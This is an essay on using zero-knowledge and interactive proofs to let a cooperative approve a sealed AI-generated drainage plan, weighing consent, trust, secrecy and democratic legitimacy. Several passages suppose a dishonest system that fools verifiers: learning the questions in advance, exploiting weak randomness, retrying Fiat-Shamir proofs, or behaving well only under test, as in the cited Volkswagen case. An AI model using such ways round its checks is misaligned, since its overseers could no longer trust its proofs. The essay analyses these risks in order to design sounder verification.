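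The method that Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested shows that an item matches a reference without revealing the item's shape or composition. The two sides decide together what is to be proved. They have to agree on the statistical test and on which differences are significant, and the inspector could choose the reference warhead from a missile in service. Both sides also agree to the secrecy before the inspection begins.

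The inspector doesn't need the design to decide whether the host has kept the treaty, so by Chwang's criterion withholding it is not a defect. The host also has a reason to be honest, because the protocol keeps his design secret only if he follows the protocol. If a false set of detectors is used on a genuine warhead, the resulting image may reveal part of the design.

### Proposals in law and audits of AI models

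*Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti et al., 2022) discusses situations in which people must either reveal more than they want to or give up an opportunity. Its first example is TargetSmart, a data firm that works for Democratic campaigns. According to the firm's legal complaint, it showed its source code and client information to a possible investor, who turned out to represent its main competitor and passed the information on. The investor had signed a nondisclosure agreement, but such an agreement can at best compensate the firm after the harm is done.

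They propose zero-knowledge proofs for four kinds of cases. The last two columns of the table are inferences from how each setting works:

| Setting | What the proof would show | What would stay hidden | Who would choose the claim | Would those affected have agreed to the secrecy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a website | The user is of legal age | Name and date of birth | Lawmakers or the website | Yes, the user wants it and the website accepts it |
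| Business deal | The source code works as claimed | The code itself | Buyer and seller | Yes, as part of the negotiations |
| Government algorithm | The algorithm meets a stated requirement | Its details | Lawmakers or an oversight body | Often not, since the people it judges have no say |
| Trade-secret lawsuit | Two secrets are similar or different | Both secrets | The parties and the court | Perhaps, unless the court imposes it |

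Government algorithms are the hardest to justify. The government wants to keep them secret so that people can't get around the rules, but the rules may have treated some of those people unfairly. A proof that the algorithm meets a general requirement doesn't show why it decided against a particular person.

Audits of AI models raise a similar problem. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, describe a framework in which a company can prove, for example, that it uses an approved model or a fair dataset. It can do so without revealing the model or the data. In symbols, the company proves that it has a secret w such that

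- C(x, w) = y,

where C is the calculation to be checked, x is public information, and y is the public result. In an audit, w could be the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, and y could be the answer that the model passes a fairness test.

Researchers have worked mostly on proving that a particular model produced a particular output, and more recently on proofs about training. Scaramuzza and colleagues tested their framework on increasingly complex models and applied it to a financial risk audit. They found it practical mainly where the company has time to compute the proofs in the background. In October 2025, they still saw a gap between protocol research and tools that software teams can use routinely.

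An audit needs a standard fixed in advance, which may come from a technical specification, the law or voluntary ethical principles. A regulator's standard prevents the company from choosing an easy claim, but a company that audits itself against its own principles can choose one, just as the planning system could offer a reassuring claim about night work. The company and the auditor may have agreed to the secrecy, but a loan applicant whom the model rejects probably hasn't.

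Scaramuzza and colleagues cite the 2015 Volkswagen scandal as a warning. The company's diesel cars contained software that detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions only during them. A proof that the cars on the road ran the approved software wouldn't have exposed this, because the approved software contained the cheating code. The auditor would have needed a proof about how the cars behaved outside the laboratory.

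AI models are often both secret and incomprehensible. A company may hide millions or billions of parameters that nobody could interpret by reading them. Publishing them might do little for most people's understanding, but it would let outside researchers run the model on their own examples and look for problems the auditor hadn't considered.

### Secrecy between unequal parties

These cases suggest when a system may keep its reasons from the people who must approve its plan. The people at risk, or somebody who represents them, should choose the claim to be proved. They should know before the questioning starts what kind of information will stay hidden and why, and be able to refuse without penalty. Either the hidden facts should make no difference to their decision once the claim is proved, or someone's right to secrecy should outweigh their interest in knowing. A warhead inspection can meet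 all these conditions. In the cooperative, sealing the whole crew list can meet them for most members, but hiding crew B from the owner of site 5 does not meet them.

One could object that the comparison with arms control is too generous to AI systems. A nuclear power has its own physicists and laboratories and can walk away from the talks, whereas the members may have no expert to tell them whether a secret matters, and their drains will go on failing if they reject the plan. A system much more capable than the members might even draft the secrecy rule itself, able to identify exactly what the rule will conceal. Agreeing to the rule is also a form of consent, and the members would be giving it with very little information.

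Inequality is a problem even between states. Philippe, Barak and Glaser note that the host would probably supply the electronic devices in a conventional inspection, and the inspector would have to check them at a site the host controls. They suggest, among other options, that the inspector supply a single-use device. The host runs it in her presence, commits to the result, and keeps the device, which he can take apart. He reveals the result once he is satisfied that the device worked as claimed. The members could likewise bring their own dice and computer to the meeting.

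The objection doesn't count against the proof, because soundness doesn't require the two sides to be equal. But soundness can't help the members choose the right claim or decide what may stay secret. They need independent advice on both, and a rule that the system must justify each thing it withholds.

More expertise also wouldn't change the fact that a state hiding its warhead designs is protecting its own secrets from another state, whereas the planning system is supposed to act on the members' behalf. The researcher in Bromwich and Millum's example could refuse to answer because her colleague had a right to privacy. The system likewise needs to cite somebody's legitimate interest, such as the firm's trade secrets or another member's private affairs. If it can't, the members should ask for the assignment and check the 20 pairs themselves.

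## Consent given on trust, and what a proof adds to it

Checking 20 pairs takes a few minutes, but many members won't bother. They have known the people on the board for years, and if the board recommends the plan, they will vote for it. Patients often decide the same way. *Potential research participants' use of information during the consent process* quotes a patient in a clinical trial who was happy to be a guinea pig but "not interested in paperwork at all". Another went along with whatever the doctors suggested, and seemed not to realize that some of what they did was for the trial rather than the treatment. In *Participation in environmental health research by placenta donation*, far from all the donors had read the information before they signed. They trusted the researcher in front of them, and they trusted the ethical guidelines to protect them.

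### Trust instead of information

Philosophers call this consent based on trust. A person gives permission because she relies on whoever is asking, not because she has weighed the information herself. In 2017, Kongsholm and Kappel asked in the journal *Bioethics* whether such consent is morally inferior to consent based on information, and concluded that it isn't. Segerdahl, in *Consent based on trust rather than information?*, describes their argument, which rests on two premises:

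- Consent matters because it protects a person's autonomy and the voluntariness of her choice, and because it guards her against manipulation and exploitation.
- Consent based on trust does all this as well as consent based on information.

The second premise is plausible for autonomy. A woman who leaves a choice to the doctor she has known for twenty years has decided for herself whom to rely on. It is less plausible for manipulation, because manipulators usually begin by winning somebody's trust. A patient who doesn't listen to the risks loses a chance to notice that something is wrong.

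But information also depends on trust. Segerdahl points out that people would hardly believe what a researcher tells them unless they trusted the researcher or the institution. He therefore prefers to see trust and information as two dimensions of the same consent. *Trustworthiness as information* (2023) goes further and treats the trustworthiness of the person asking for consent as information. It argues that understanding either a description of the act or its context can be enough, whereas Dougherty requires both.

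A physician, Matthew Cote, raised a more serious objection in a comment on Segerdahl's post. Patients trust a doctor because they assume that she wants what is best for them. In a trial she can't promise that, since nobody knows yet whether the new treatment is better or worse, and she also needs patients to complete her study, so the usual reason for trusting her is missing. The orchard's owner has the same difficulty with the board. She may trust it to do what is good for the cooperative, but that may include sending excavators through her trees.

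### Trust that a person can check

Cote's objection is about whether people have good reason for their trust. *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics* (O'Neill, 2002) recounts how critics attacked the traditional doctor-patient relationship on this ground. They argued that patients trusted doctors as small children trust their parents, because they had no alternative and couldn't tell well-placed trust from misplaced trust. The critics concluded that people place their trust well only when they understand a proposal and are free to refuse it.

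By that standard, a member who has seen only a zero-knowledge proof trusts the plan almost blindly. O'Neill, in *Some limits of informed consent*, sets a standard that is easier to meet. She thinks consent is important because it gives reasonable assurance that nobody has deceived or coerced the person. For this, the person needs only a limited amount of accurate information, an easy way to get more, and an easy way to withdraw consent. A person who doesn't ask for more has judged that the information she has is enough.

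Sealed crew assignments conflict with this standard, because the system will at some point refuse to tell a member more, even if she wants to know. Further proofs offer a partial substitute. For example, a member could ask whether any machine will cross her orchard in May. The system could answer yes or no and prove that the answer is true of the plan it has committed to, so she wouldn't have to take the answer on trust. Each answer would give away at most one bit of knowledge. With enough questions, members could piece together the whole plan, so the firm might limit each member to questions about her own land.

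Such access also protects members who never use it. Eyal (2012), in *Using informed consent to save trust*, observes that the mere possibility of an audit deters researchers from abusing patients, whether or not the patients understand the risks. Eyal presents this as a problem for justifying informed consent by the need to preserve trust. If trust were all that mattered, patients would need access to the facts, but nobody would have to make sure they understood them.

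In another of Eyal's examples, a nurse could add a helpful drug to a patient's drip late at night, after he has refused it, and nobody would find out. Public trust would almost certainly survive, yet the act seems wrong. It would be just as wrong for a crew to cross the orchard while the owner was abroad and remove every trace. O'Neill also hopes that informed consent will help restore trust, but Eyal's examples show that this can't be the whole reason for requiring it. They don't count against her main reason, because the nurse forces treatment on someone who has refused it.

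### What the members rely on instead

*Epistemic Trust in Scientific Experts* describes how researchers usually get consent from people who can't judge the research themselves. A researcher presents herself as an expert and gives assurances about the study, and people take her word for it. In an interactive proof, the system's assurances make no difference. Soundness holds against every prover, so the members can become convinced that the plan respects the list even if they believe the system is dishonest.

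They still have to rely on five other things, and each can fail:

- The claim may be the wrong one. A plan can respect every forbidden pair and still give crew A all the night shifts.
- The records may be incomplete, for example because the clerk left a pair off the list.
- The system may find out the questions in advance.
- If the protocol depends on a mathematical problem being hard, somebody may know how to solve it.
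- The people who designed the procedure may have made a mistake, or may secretly work for the firm.

As Aaronson warns, the map protocol proves nothing if Merlin can see every coin toss in Arthur's study, because he can then pass any number of rounds. Even a partial view weakens the proof. If Merlin sees nine tosses in ten and guesses the rest, he passes each round with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × ½ = 0.95. A false claim then survives 20 rounds about 36 percent of the time, compared with less than once in a million if he sees no tosses.

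A member's laptop can leak her choices in a less obvious way. Suppose its software generates her pairs from a secret four-digit number, and the system has a copy of the software. Only 10,000 sequences of questions are then possible, and after five rounds the system can nearly always identify hers. From then on it can predict which two boxes she will open, and needs good labels only in those. A system whose best assignment has one clash would get through all 135 rounds about 77 percent of the time. The twenty-sided die avoids this problem, provided nobody has tampered with it and no camera is pointing at the table.

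Aaronson asks whether such assumptions bring something new into mathematics. They may only make an old fact more obvious. David Deutsch argues that every proof is a physical process in a brain or a computer, and that its validity depends on our beliefs about physics. On his view, a member who checks the 12-line list by hand also relies on her eyes and on the ink staying in place.

Some protocols need further assumptions about what the prover can't do. If the cooperative questioned two copies of the system separately, as a detective questions two suspects, it might have to assume that the copies couldn't communicate. Aaronson notes that in some of these protocols, even provers that can't communicate could use quantum entanglement to coordinate their lies.

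The protocols also differ in whether the members depend on a problem being hard to solve. The map protocol needs no such assumption. In the crew protocol, the encryption protects the firm's secret, and breaking it wouldn't help the system pass with a bad plan. But if the system could find two plans with the same root, it could prove its claim about one and send the crews out with the other. The members therefore rely on a conjecture that finding two such plans is too hard, and the system may be better at mathematics than the people who proposed that conjecture.

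A design error can be as small as forgetting to check that every slip carries an A, B or C. If the programmer checked only that the two labels differ, the system could write D on some slips, and a plan that needs four crews would then pass every round.

More rounds fix none of these problems. If each of the five things has an independent 99 percent chance of being in order, all five will be in order about 95 percent of the time. The protocol's own error of one in a thousand adds little to the remaining chance of failure, which is about 5 percent.

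The members are still better off than if they had to rely on the system's honesty. They can examine the die, publish the list and hire their own cryptographer before the vote, and they can reuse much of this work for next year's plan. *All you Need is Trust?*, a study of public attitudes to genomic research in Sri Lanka, suggests "informed trust" as a possible basis for consent where few people have scientific training. It leaves open how researchers can show that they are trustworthy without simply exploiting the trust people already have. Letting people inspect the procedure is part of an answer, but it shows only that the procedure is reliable, not that the firm behind it is trustworthy.

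### Is reliance on a procedure trust?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers regard trust as reliance "plus some extra factor", in Katherine Hawley's words, but disagree about what the factor is. Annette Baier, whom the encyclopedia also quotes, sees the difference in how people react to being let down. If I trust someone who fails me, I may feel betrayed and not just disappointed.

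The members will be disappointed if the die has a factory flaw, but if the clerk filed down one of its corners, he has betrayed them. They only rely on dice, ink and hash functions, whereas they trust the clerk, the programmer and the cryptographer. A procedure therefore still requires them to trust people, but it lets them choose which people.

While questioning the system, the members do nearly the opposite of trusting it. They assume that it may lie and set things up so that lying won't work. The encyclopedia notes that beyond a certain point, the more closely we monitor someone, the less we trust them. It is misleading to describe the members' approval as trust in the system backed by a test, because they no longer need to trust the system at all about the 20 pairs.

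The proof gives members no reason to trust the system on other matters. Eyal stresses that one person normally trusts another to do something in particular. A dishonest system with a valid assignment passes 135 rounds as easily as an honest one, so passing is no evidence that it is honest about costs or routes. Members who have watched it succeed all evening may still feel that it is, so a proof could make them trust the system too much.

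They also have to trust somebody after the vote. Eli Benjamin Israel (2024) argues in *Hypatia* that consent is valid only if the person giving it can justifiably trust the other side to do no more than she agreed to. This seems too strict, because a man who lends his bicycle to an unreliable cousin has still permitted the cousin to ride it. But the orchard's owner has good reason to refuse a crew she expects to ignore the plan. A foreman can check his orders against the root in the minutes, but she still has to trust him to follow them.

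### Consent to any plan that passes

Suppose the motion allows the board to carry out any plan with property P, where P is whatever the members have tested. The members haven't read the plan, but they understand the rule they are voting for. One could argue that they have therefore consented to every plan that satisfies the rule, including the one the system has chosen.

O'Neill gives a reason for doubt, which is that consent to an act under one description doesn't automatically extend to whatever follows from that description, logically or causally. At Alder Hey Hospital in the UK, parents who had consented to the removal of tissue objected that they hadn't consented to the removal of organs. O'Neill thinks the parents were right as a point of logic, even though organs consist of tissue. Likewise, the owner may have agreed to any plan with property P without agreeing to one that crosses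 her orchard, even if the system's plan has P and crosses it.

Biobanks deal with this problem by asking for broad consent, in which donors agree to rules for how their tissue is used rather than to each study. Segerdahl describes a model in which the biobank explains why it can't name future projects, tells donors what kinds of research it supports, and lets them limit how researchers may use their samples. O'Neill considers completely specific consent an illusion, because any description could be more detailed. She thinks general consent, with proper safeguards, should cover later studies that use anonymous data.

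Some donors would still prefer more say. *In Defence of informed consent for health record research* cites a US study in which 75 percent of people agreed that they would have more trust if they consented to every specific use of samples. *Introducing dynamic consent for improved trust and privacy in research* argues for dynamic consent, which lets donors revise their choices as research goes on.

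The argument for broad consent is weaker in the cooperative than in a biobank, because the system's plan already exists, whereas a biobank can't describe studies that nobody has designed yet. The risk is also higher in the cooperative, where an excavator can kill an apple tree. Research on stored tissue adds little or no risk for the donor, which is why even Cote accepts less specific consent for it. And a biobank's rules cover what will happen to the donor's own tissue, while the rule on forbidden pairs has nothing to do with the orchard.

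Whether the owner has given real consent therefore depends on what P covers. Suppose each of the 12 sites has four possible access routes. The rule on pairs excludes none of the 4¹² combinations of routes, which number almost 17 million. If P is only this rule, an owner who agrees to any plan with P has not specified where anyone may drive.

Suppose P also requires machines to stay on existing tracks, keep out of orchards in blossom and carry out only listed operations. P then describes what others may do on the owner's land, and she can permit that without knowing which plan the system has chosen. Her consent is as real as a donor's consent to rules of use. It covers only what P allows, so a crew that needs a new track has to ask her again.

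Members can test the wording of P before they vote. They could ask an adviser to draw up the worst plan for each member that would still pass. A member who would accept that plan can agree to any other plan that passes without reading it. If the adviser finds a plan that passes but puts a trench across the only road to a member's house, the members need a stricter P.

### Giving up the right to reasons

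A member may not want to know why the plan works, and may waive her right to be told. Medical staff often meet people who want to do something similar. In *Ethical concerns when recruiting children with cancer for research*, Swedish professionals described parents who wanted to consent on the spot, so staff had to insist on informing them. One professional described a conflict between respecting a family's wish not to know and meeting the requirement for informed consent.

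O'Neill's standard favors the family because it lets people control how much information they receive, but it also requires that the information be available if they want it. Vincent, the patient in Millum and Bromwich's example who pictured a thinner needle, could have looked at the equipment beforehand but chose not to, and the consent form described the needle accurately. A member who faces a sealed plan doesn't have the option of looking.

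A member who waives an explanation still has the power to refuse, because she keeps her vote and her right to withdraw. Eyal imagines a patient who gives up that power. She is a devout Catholic who expects to lose her faith during a long treatment, so she chooses a hospital run by nuns, who will impose the care she now wants even if she later objects. Eyal notes that this would violate the ordinary requirements of consent.

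She should also keep her right to complain. O'Neill reports that some sociologists suspect that what people call patient autonomy is only a right to refuse, which can shift formal responsibility onto patients who feel powerless. A firm could use a waiver in the same way, by telling members after a disaster that they had chosen not to ask.

For a waiver to be valid, she plausibly needs to understand:

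- what kind of information she is giving up, and whether anyone could explain it to her;
- what could depend on it, for example that without the reasons she can't tell which changes to the list would break the plan;
- that she may ask for it instead, or vote no, without penalty;
- how she can change her mind, and until when.

This seems to start a regress. She needs some information to waive other information, and to waive the first kind too, she would have to understand what she was giving up. The regress stops only if she understands something and doesn't waive it. The four points above can stop it, because somebody can explain them in a few minutes, however large the plan is.

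But whether they are enough depends on what she gives up. If she waives the explanation of why the plan respects the list, they can be enough. The proof has established that the plan respects it, and what anyone may do on her land doesn't depend on whether she knows how the crews take turns.

If she waives disclosure of the routes and dates, she still has to know how much harm they could do to understand what could depend on them. Since she can't see them, she has to rely on somebody's description. If the firm wrote that description, she is trusting the firm again, and the proof about the crew pairs gives her no reason to. If the system instead proved a limit on the damage to her crop, she could leave the route unread and rely on the members' damage model rather than the firm's description.

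## Whether one approver's conviction can be passed to others

Few plans go to a vote of everyone they affect. Suppose the members of the 12-site district elect a committee of five to question the system for them. The committee rolls its twenty-sided die for 135 rounds, finds no clash, and returns with a record of every locked box, every pair it picked and every key it received. A member who wasn't there reads the record. It gives her no reason to believe the claim unless she trusts the committee, however carefully she checks it.

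### A record that anyone could have written

Suppose again that the list pairs sites 3, 7 and 11 with one another. Here are three rounds from each of two records:

| Round | One record | Another record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sites 3 and 7: B, C | Sites 7 and 11: C, A |
| 2 | Sites 7 and 11: A, C | Sites 3 and 11: A, B |
| 3 | Sites 3 and 11: B, A | Sites 3 and 7: C, A |

The record on the left comes from questioning a system with a valid assignment. The one on the right comes from the simulator, which has no assignment and throws away every round where it guessed the pair wrong. In both records the pairs are on the list, the labels differ and the keys fit. An honest system shuffles its labels every round, so it could have produced either record. The boxes that stayed locked don't help the reader tell the records apart, since she can't look inside them.

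A forger can fake the rounds even when no valid plan exists. Three crews cannot satisfy the practice list with all six pairs among sites 1, 2, 3 and 4, but the simulator would still produce 135 flawless rounds for it.

The committee members are convinced because they know that they picked each pair only after the system had locked the boxes, and that they discarded no rounds. The record can't show either fact, so the absent member has to take their word for both. Suppose she thinks that if the plan were bad, the committee would have a 5 percent chance of presenting a forged record. Then the record favors the claim by at most 20 to 1, whether it contains 135 rounds or 135,000. For the person who rolled the die, 135 successful rounds favor the claim by more than 1,000 to 1.

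If the system digitally signed each message, the committee could no longer forge the record alone. But the committee and the firm could still have agreed on the pairs beforehand, and a video of the session wouldn't rule this out either.

### A theorem that nobody else can claim

Some provers don't want the people they convince to be able to convince others. *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It* (Blum, 1987), a lecture given at the 1986 International Congress of Mathematicians, shows how a mathematician can convince a colleague of a theorem without enabling him to prove it to anyone else.

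His main example is a Hamilton cycle, a round trip that visits every dot of a graph exactly once. Suppose the system claims to know such a trip for an inspector who must visit all 12 sites using only the tracks on the map. Each round goes as follows:

1. The system puts the names of the 12 sites into 12 numbered boxes in random order. For each of the 66 pairs of boxes, it prepares another box containing a 1 if a track joins the two sites and a 0 if not. It locks all 78 boxes.
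2. The verifier tosses a coin.
3. On heads, the system opens everything, and the verifier checks that the boxes describe the real map. On tails, it opens only the 12 track boxes along its round trip, and she checks that they form a single ring and all contain a 1.

A system that doesn't know a round trip can prepare for heads or tails but not both, so it passes k rounds with probability at most 1/2ᵏ. After ten rounds, this probability is below one in a thousand. Blum gives a similar two-way test for three-coloring. With that test, the crew protocol would need ten rounds instead of 135, but each round would use 702 boxes instead of 12.

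On heads, the verifier sees the map in random order, and on tails she sees a random ring through boxes whose site names stay hidden. She could have produced either one herself, so Blum concludes that she can't prove the theorem to anyone else "without proving it from scratch". He also gives a simulator for the whole conversation, which needs two attempts per round on average.

What protects the mathematician is a handicap for the committee, which has to account to people who were not in the room.

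### Three ways to convince people who were absent

The absent members need some assurance that the system couldn't foresee the questions. One way to provide it is to draw the questions from a public source of randomness:

1. The system locks the boxes for all 135 rounds and publishes a fingerprint of them in Friday's newspaper.
2. Public lottery draws held after Friday determine which pairs to open.
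3. The system publishes the locked boxes and the keys for those pairs, and anyone can check them against the fingerprint and the draws.

A lottery that draws six balls from 49 has about 14 million outcomes, so one draw can pick five pairs and the test would take 27 draws. A forger can still make up a record and the draws to go with it, but he can't make a record that fits the real draws and a fingerprint printed before them. The method therefore convinces anyone who believes that nobody could predict or rig the lottery and that the system couldn't later fit different boxes to the same fingerprint.

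When a member chose the pairs, locking all the boxes at once put secrecy at risk, because she could base her choices on the locked boxes. A lottery's draws don't depend on the boxes, so a simulator can invent the draws first and then fill the boxes to match.

The members should also accept only one fingerprint. If the system could publish a thousand fingerprints and later mention only one that passed, a bad plan would succeed about 63 percent of the time.

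The committee could instead rely on many independent questioners. After the system has locked the boxes for a round, each of five people writes a number from 0 to 19 and seals it in an envelope. They open the envelopes together, add the numbers, and use the remainder after division by 20 to choose the pair. If the numbers are 7, 12, 3, 19 and 5, the sum is 46, so they open pair 6. All 20 pairs are equally likely if at least one person picks at random and keeps the number secret, whatever the other four do. Without the envelopes, the last person to speak could choose the result.

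An absent member then has to believe only that at least one of the five was honest and would have reported any cheating. If each had an independent 30 percent chance of working for the firm, the chance that all five did would be about 1 in 400. But if all five use a random-number program that the firm supplied, they offer no more protection than one person would. The absent member could also phone in her own number once the boxes are locked. She would then be one of the questioners and would no longer depend on a record.

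The third remedy, the Fiat-Shamir method, needs no questioner at all. It is named after the cryptographers Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir, and it replaces the questioner with a hash function, whose fingerprints look random:

1. The system encrypts the labels for all rounds.
2. It applies the hash function to the list of forbidden pairs and all the encrypted boxes. The result determines which pair to open in each round.
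3. It opens those boxes and publishes everything as a single file.
4. Any reader can recompute the hash, confirm that the system opened the right pairs, and check the labels.

The system can't choose the questions first and fill the boxes to match, because changing any box changes the questions. But it can privately discard failed attempts and try again. If a bad plan passes 135 rounds with probability 0.001, the system needs only about a thousand attempts to find a file that passes. The file therefore needs many more rounds. With 1,730 rounds, each attempt succeeds with probability below 2⁻¹²⁸, so a system making a trillion attempts per second for a century would still almost certainly fail.

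The added assumption is that the system has no better way to find a favorable result than trying one file after another. Nobody has proved this for the hash functions in use. Cryptographers have also constructed artificial protocols that are sound with a live questioner but become unsound when any hash function replaces her. Accepting this assumption lets a member check the file years later without trusting the committee or the firm.

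A related approach gives the prover and all readers of the proof the same random string in advance. Manuel Blum, Paul Feldman and Silvio Micali introduced this idea in a 1988 paper on non-interactive zero-knowledge proofs (listed in Carnegie Mellon University's *Manuel Blum*).

With a public draw or a hash function, everybody can be convinced that the plan respects the list without learning who will work where. Unlike the original protocol, the proof also lets readers convince others. Cryptographers show that nothing about the assignment leaks by letting the simulator choose the draws or the outputs of the hash function. A real reader can't choose them, so she couldn't have forged the file.

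### Must a proof convince people who trust nobody?

Philosophers of mathematics have argued about a similar problem. Mathematicians use randomized tests to find large prime numbers for encryption, but they don't accept such a test as proof that a number is prime. Fallis (2002), in *What Do Mathematicians Want?*, finds no good reason for this refusal.

Fallis's example is Michael Rabin's test for whether a number n is prime. If n is not prime, more than three-quarters of the numbers below it are "witnesses", and a quick calculation with any one of them shows that n is not prime. The chance that 20 numbers picked at random would include no witness is then less than one in a trillion. The traditional method is to divide n by every number up to its square root. For a 20-digit number, this can take ten billion divisions, and a mistake is possible in each. Fallis concludes that the random test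 can be more reliable.

He also disputes that mistakes in deductive proofs are easier to correct later. He points out that mathematicians took eleven years to find the error in Kempe's supposed proof of the four-color theorem, whereas anyone who doubts a random test can try more numbers. The reason also can't be that mathematicians want to understand why a theorem is true, because they value such understanding but don't require it, and ten billion divisions provide little of it.

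Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, accepts all this for the sake of argument, but thinks Fallis overlooked a social reason. Mathematicians want transferable proofs, which can convince an expert just by her considering the steps, without relying on anyone's testimony. A random test doesn't meet this standard. The author can publish the numbers she tried, but up to a quarter of the numbers below a composite n are not witnesses, so a dishonest author can often find a hundred of them and present them as a random sample. A reader of the committee's record has the same problem, because she sees the questions but not how the committee chose them.

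Easwaran also considers requiring everyone to use a standard list of "random" numbers, such as the digits of π. He objects that an author who is free to choose which number to call prime could search for one that happens to pass the test with that list. In the crew protocol, a list known beforehand would be useless, since the system could put good labels in just the places the reader would check. The lottery avoids this because it is drawn after the boxes are filled. Fiat-Shamir still allows cherry-picking, but can make it take impractically long.

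Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, replies that readers can run the test themselves. Readers fill gaps in their own ways even in ordinary proofs. If an author writes that 3/10 is less than 4/13, one reader may cross-multiply while another compares decimals. So a mathematician can state that 2^6,972,593 − 1, a number with more than two million digits, is prime, and suggest that readers try Rabin's test for as many rounds as they like. They don't need to know which numbers she used, since that is a fact about her own history. Requiring readers only to think about what she wrote, without choosing random numbers, assumes from the start that deduction is better.

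Easwaran had anticipated part of this. A reader who repeats the test uses different numbers, so he thinks she gets new evidence rather than the same proof. He compares this to repeating an experiment and leaves open whether mathematicians should insist on more. In his reply, *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians* (2011), Fallis agrees that the community's goals matter but denies that transferability explains why mathematicians completely reject probabilistic proofs.

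Whether a repeated test counts as the same proof matters little for approving a plan. Jackson's point that readers can test for themselves matters more, but it only partly applies to the cooperative. Anyone who has the number can run Rabin's test, but the absent member can't test the crew plan alone because only the system can open the boxes. She can test it only if the system stays available to every member who wants to question it, and the firm may switch it off after the committee's session.

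A Fiat-Shamir file comes closer to Easwaran's standard than Rabin's test does. Its reader can recompute the questions, so she doesn't need to know how anyone chose them. But she has to accept an unproven assumption about the hash function, so the file is transferable only among people who accept that assumption.

Most members will never open the file. Easwaran notes that mathematicians also rely on testimony outside their own specialties, but they don't have to take any step on trust when every proof is transferable. Similarly, a member who distrusts the committee can give the file to an expert she chooses.

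### Representatives who cannot say why

Suppose the county takes over the drains, and five councillors approve the plan for 60,000 residents. The county can send excavators onto private land without the owner's consent, so the councillors need more than a correct conclusion. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) argues that people who govern others must meet a publicity requirement, which means that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine that those in power follow proper procedures and have the right to decide.

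Lazar bases this partly on a comparison with consent. Citizens who let somebody exercise power in secret are like a person who agrees to something without knowing what it is. In one of his examples, a town uses a computer to pick 100 litter constables at random, notifies only them, and keeps no record. When one of them orders a passerby to pick up some litter, she can't show that she has any authority, and Lazar thinks the town has failed to give her any. Similarly, a committee that holds only a zero-knowledge record can't show residents that the plan passed, but it can solve this by publishing a file that anyone can check.

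But the publicity requirement covers more than whether the plan passed. According to Lazar, residents need to be able to learn which rules the decision followed, what evidence it used, whether it treated like cases alike, and which people were responsible for what. They don't need the technical details of the system. Even without knowing why the plan works, the committee can explain who chose the claims, where the list came from, how the questions were drawn, and what other plans it considered.

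The committee may still be unable to answer a particular resident's question. Suppose two farms have equally bad drains, and the plan repairs one in March and the other in November. The second farmer asks why he has to wait. If the committee tested only the forbidden pairs, it can't give him a reason, and it doesn't know whether the system had an acceptable one.

A proof can help the committee give reasons if the claim it proves is a rule for deciding between people. For example, the county could publish a score for how urgent each repair is, hold a public draw to break ties, and have the system prove that the plan follows the resulting order. The committee could then tell the farmer that his drain had the same score as his neighbor's and lost the draw. This gives him a real reason without revealing which crew will come. The rule about forbidden pairs excludes some plans but doesn't explain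 the choice among the rest.

Lazar also argues that a community governs itself only if it has some access to the reasons of those who act for it. In his example, someone who bases every decision on a horoscope and happens to do well is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. The argument is strongest where the plan contains a value judgement, such as whose field should suffer for whose benefit. It is weak where the system chose between two equally good crews, since there may be nothing for anyone to endorse.

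One can reply that representatives already rely on experts. A councillor who votes for a bridge may be unable to explain the stress calculations, but people still accept her vote as legitimate. The committee is better off than she is on the tested claim, because the proof doesn't depend on the honesty of whoever makes the claim.

Lazar answers a related objection, that patients prefer a treatment that works to one that somebody can explain. He says this is reasonable in medicine because researchers can test treatments in trials, patients have good grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same outcome. Much the same is true of the bridge. Engineers have a long record of building bridges that stand, they lose their livelihoods if one falls, and they don't usually profit from putting it in the wrong place. The committee can also ask the engineer what would happen if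 the river rose, and another engineer can check the answer. A firm that sells planning software and seals its plan offers much less of this assurance. The committee can therefore rely on experts instead of explaining why no two paired sites share a crew, but it still has to explain why one farmer waits until November.

In *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy*, Brinkmann (2023) argues that ordinary people may be unable to find out whether power is legitimate, because injustice can make power illegitimate and can be hard to see. He describes a student of color whose elite college treats him worse than his classmates in many subtle ways. The student drops out, and his tutors, his peers and perhaps even he conclude that he lacked talent.

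This is a good reason not to treat a public proof as a guarantee. The plan might follow every published rule and still consistently give tenants the worst dates, and noticing the pattern could take a statistical study. But this does little to justify secrecy that the committee could avoid. Brinkmann himself finds it morally troubling to conscript a man into a just war when only top politicians and diplomats know why it is just.

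Representatives can also answer for a decision by accepting the consequences, even when they can't give every reason for it. Lazar wants explanations to identify what each person contributed, so that the public can challenge those in power and replace them. If excavators ruin an orchard in May, the committee may be unable to explain why the system chose that route, but it can admit that it never asked whether the trees would be in blossom, and residents can vote it out for that.
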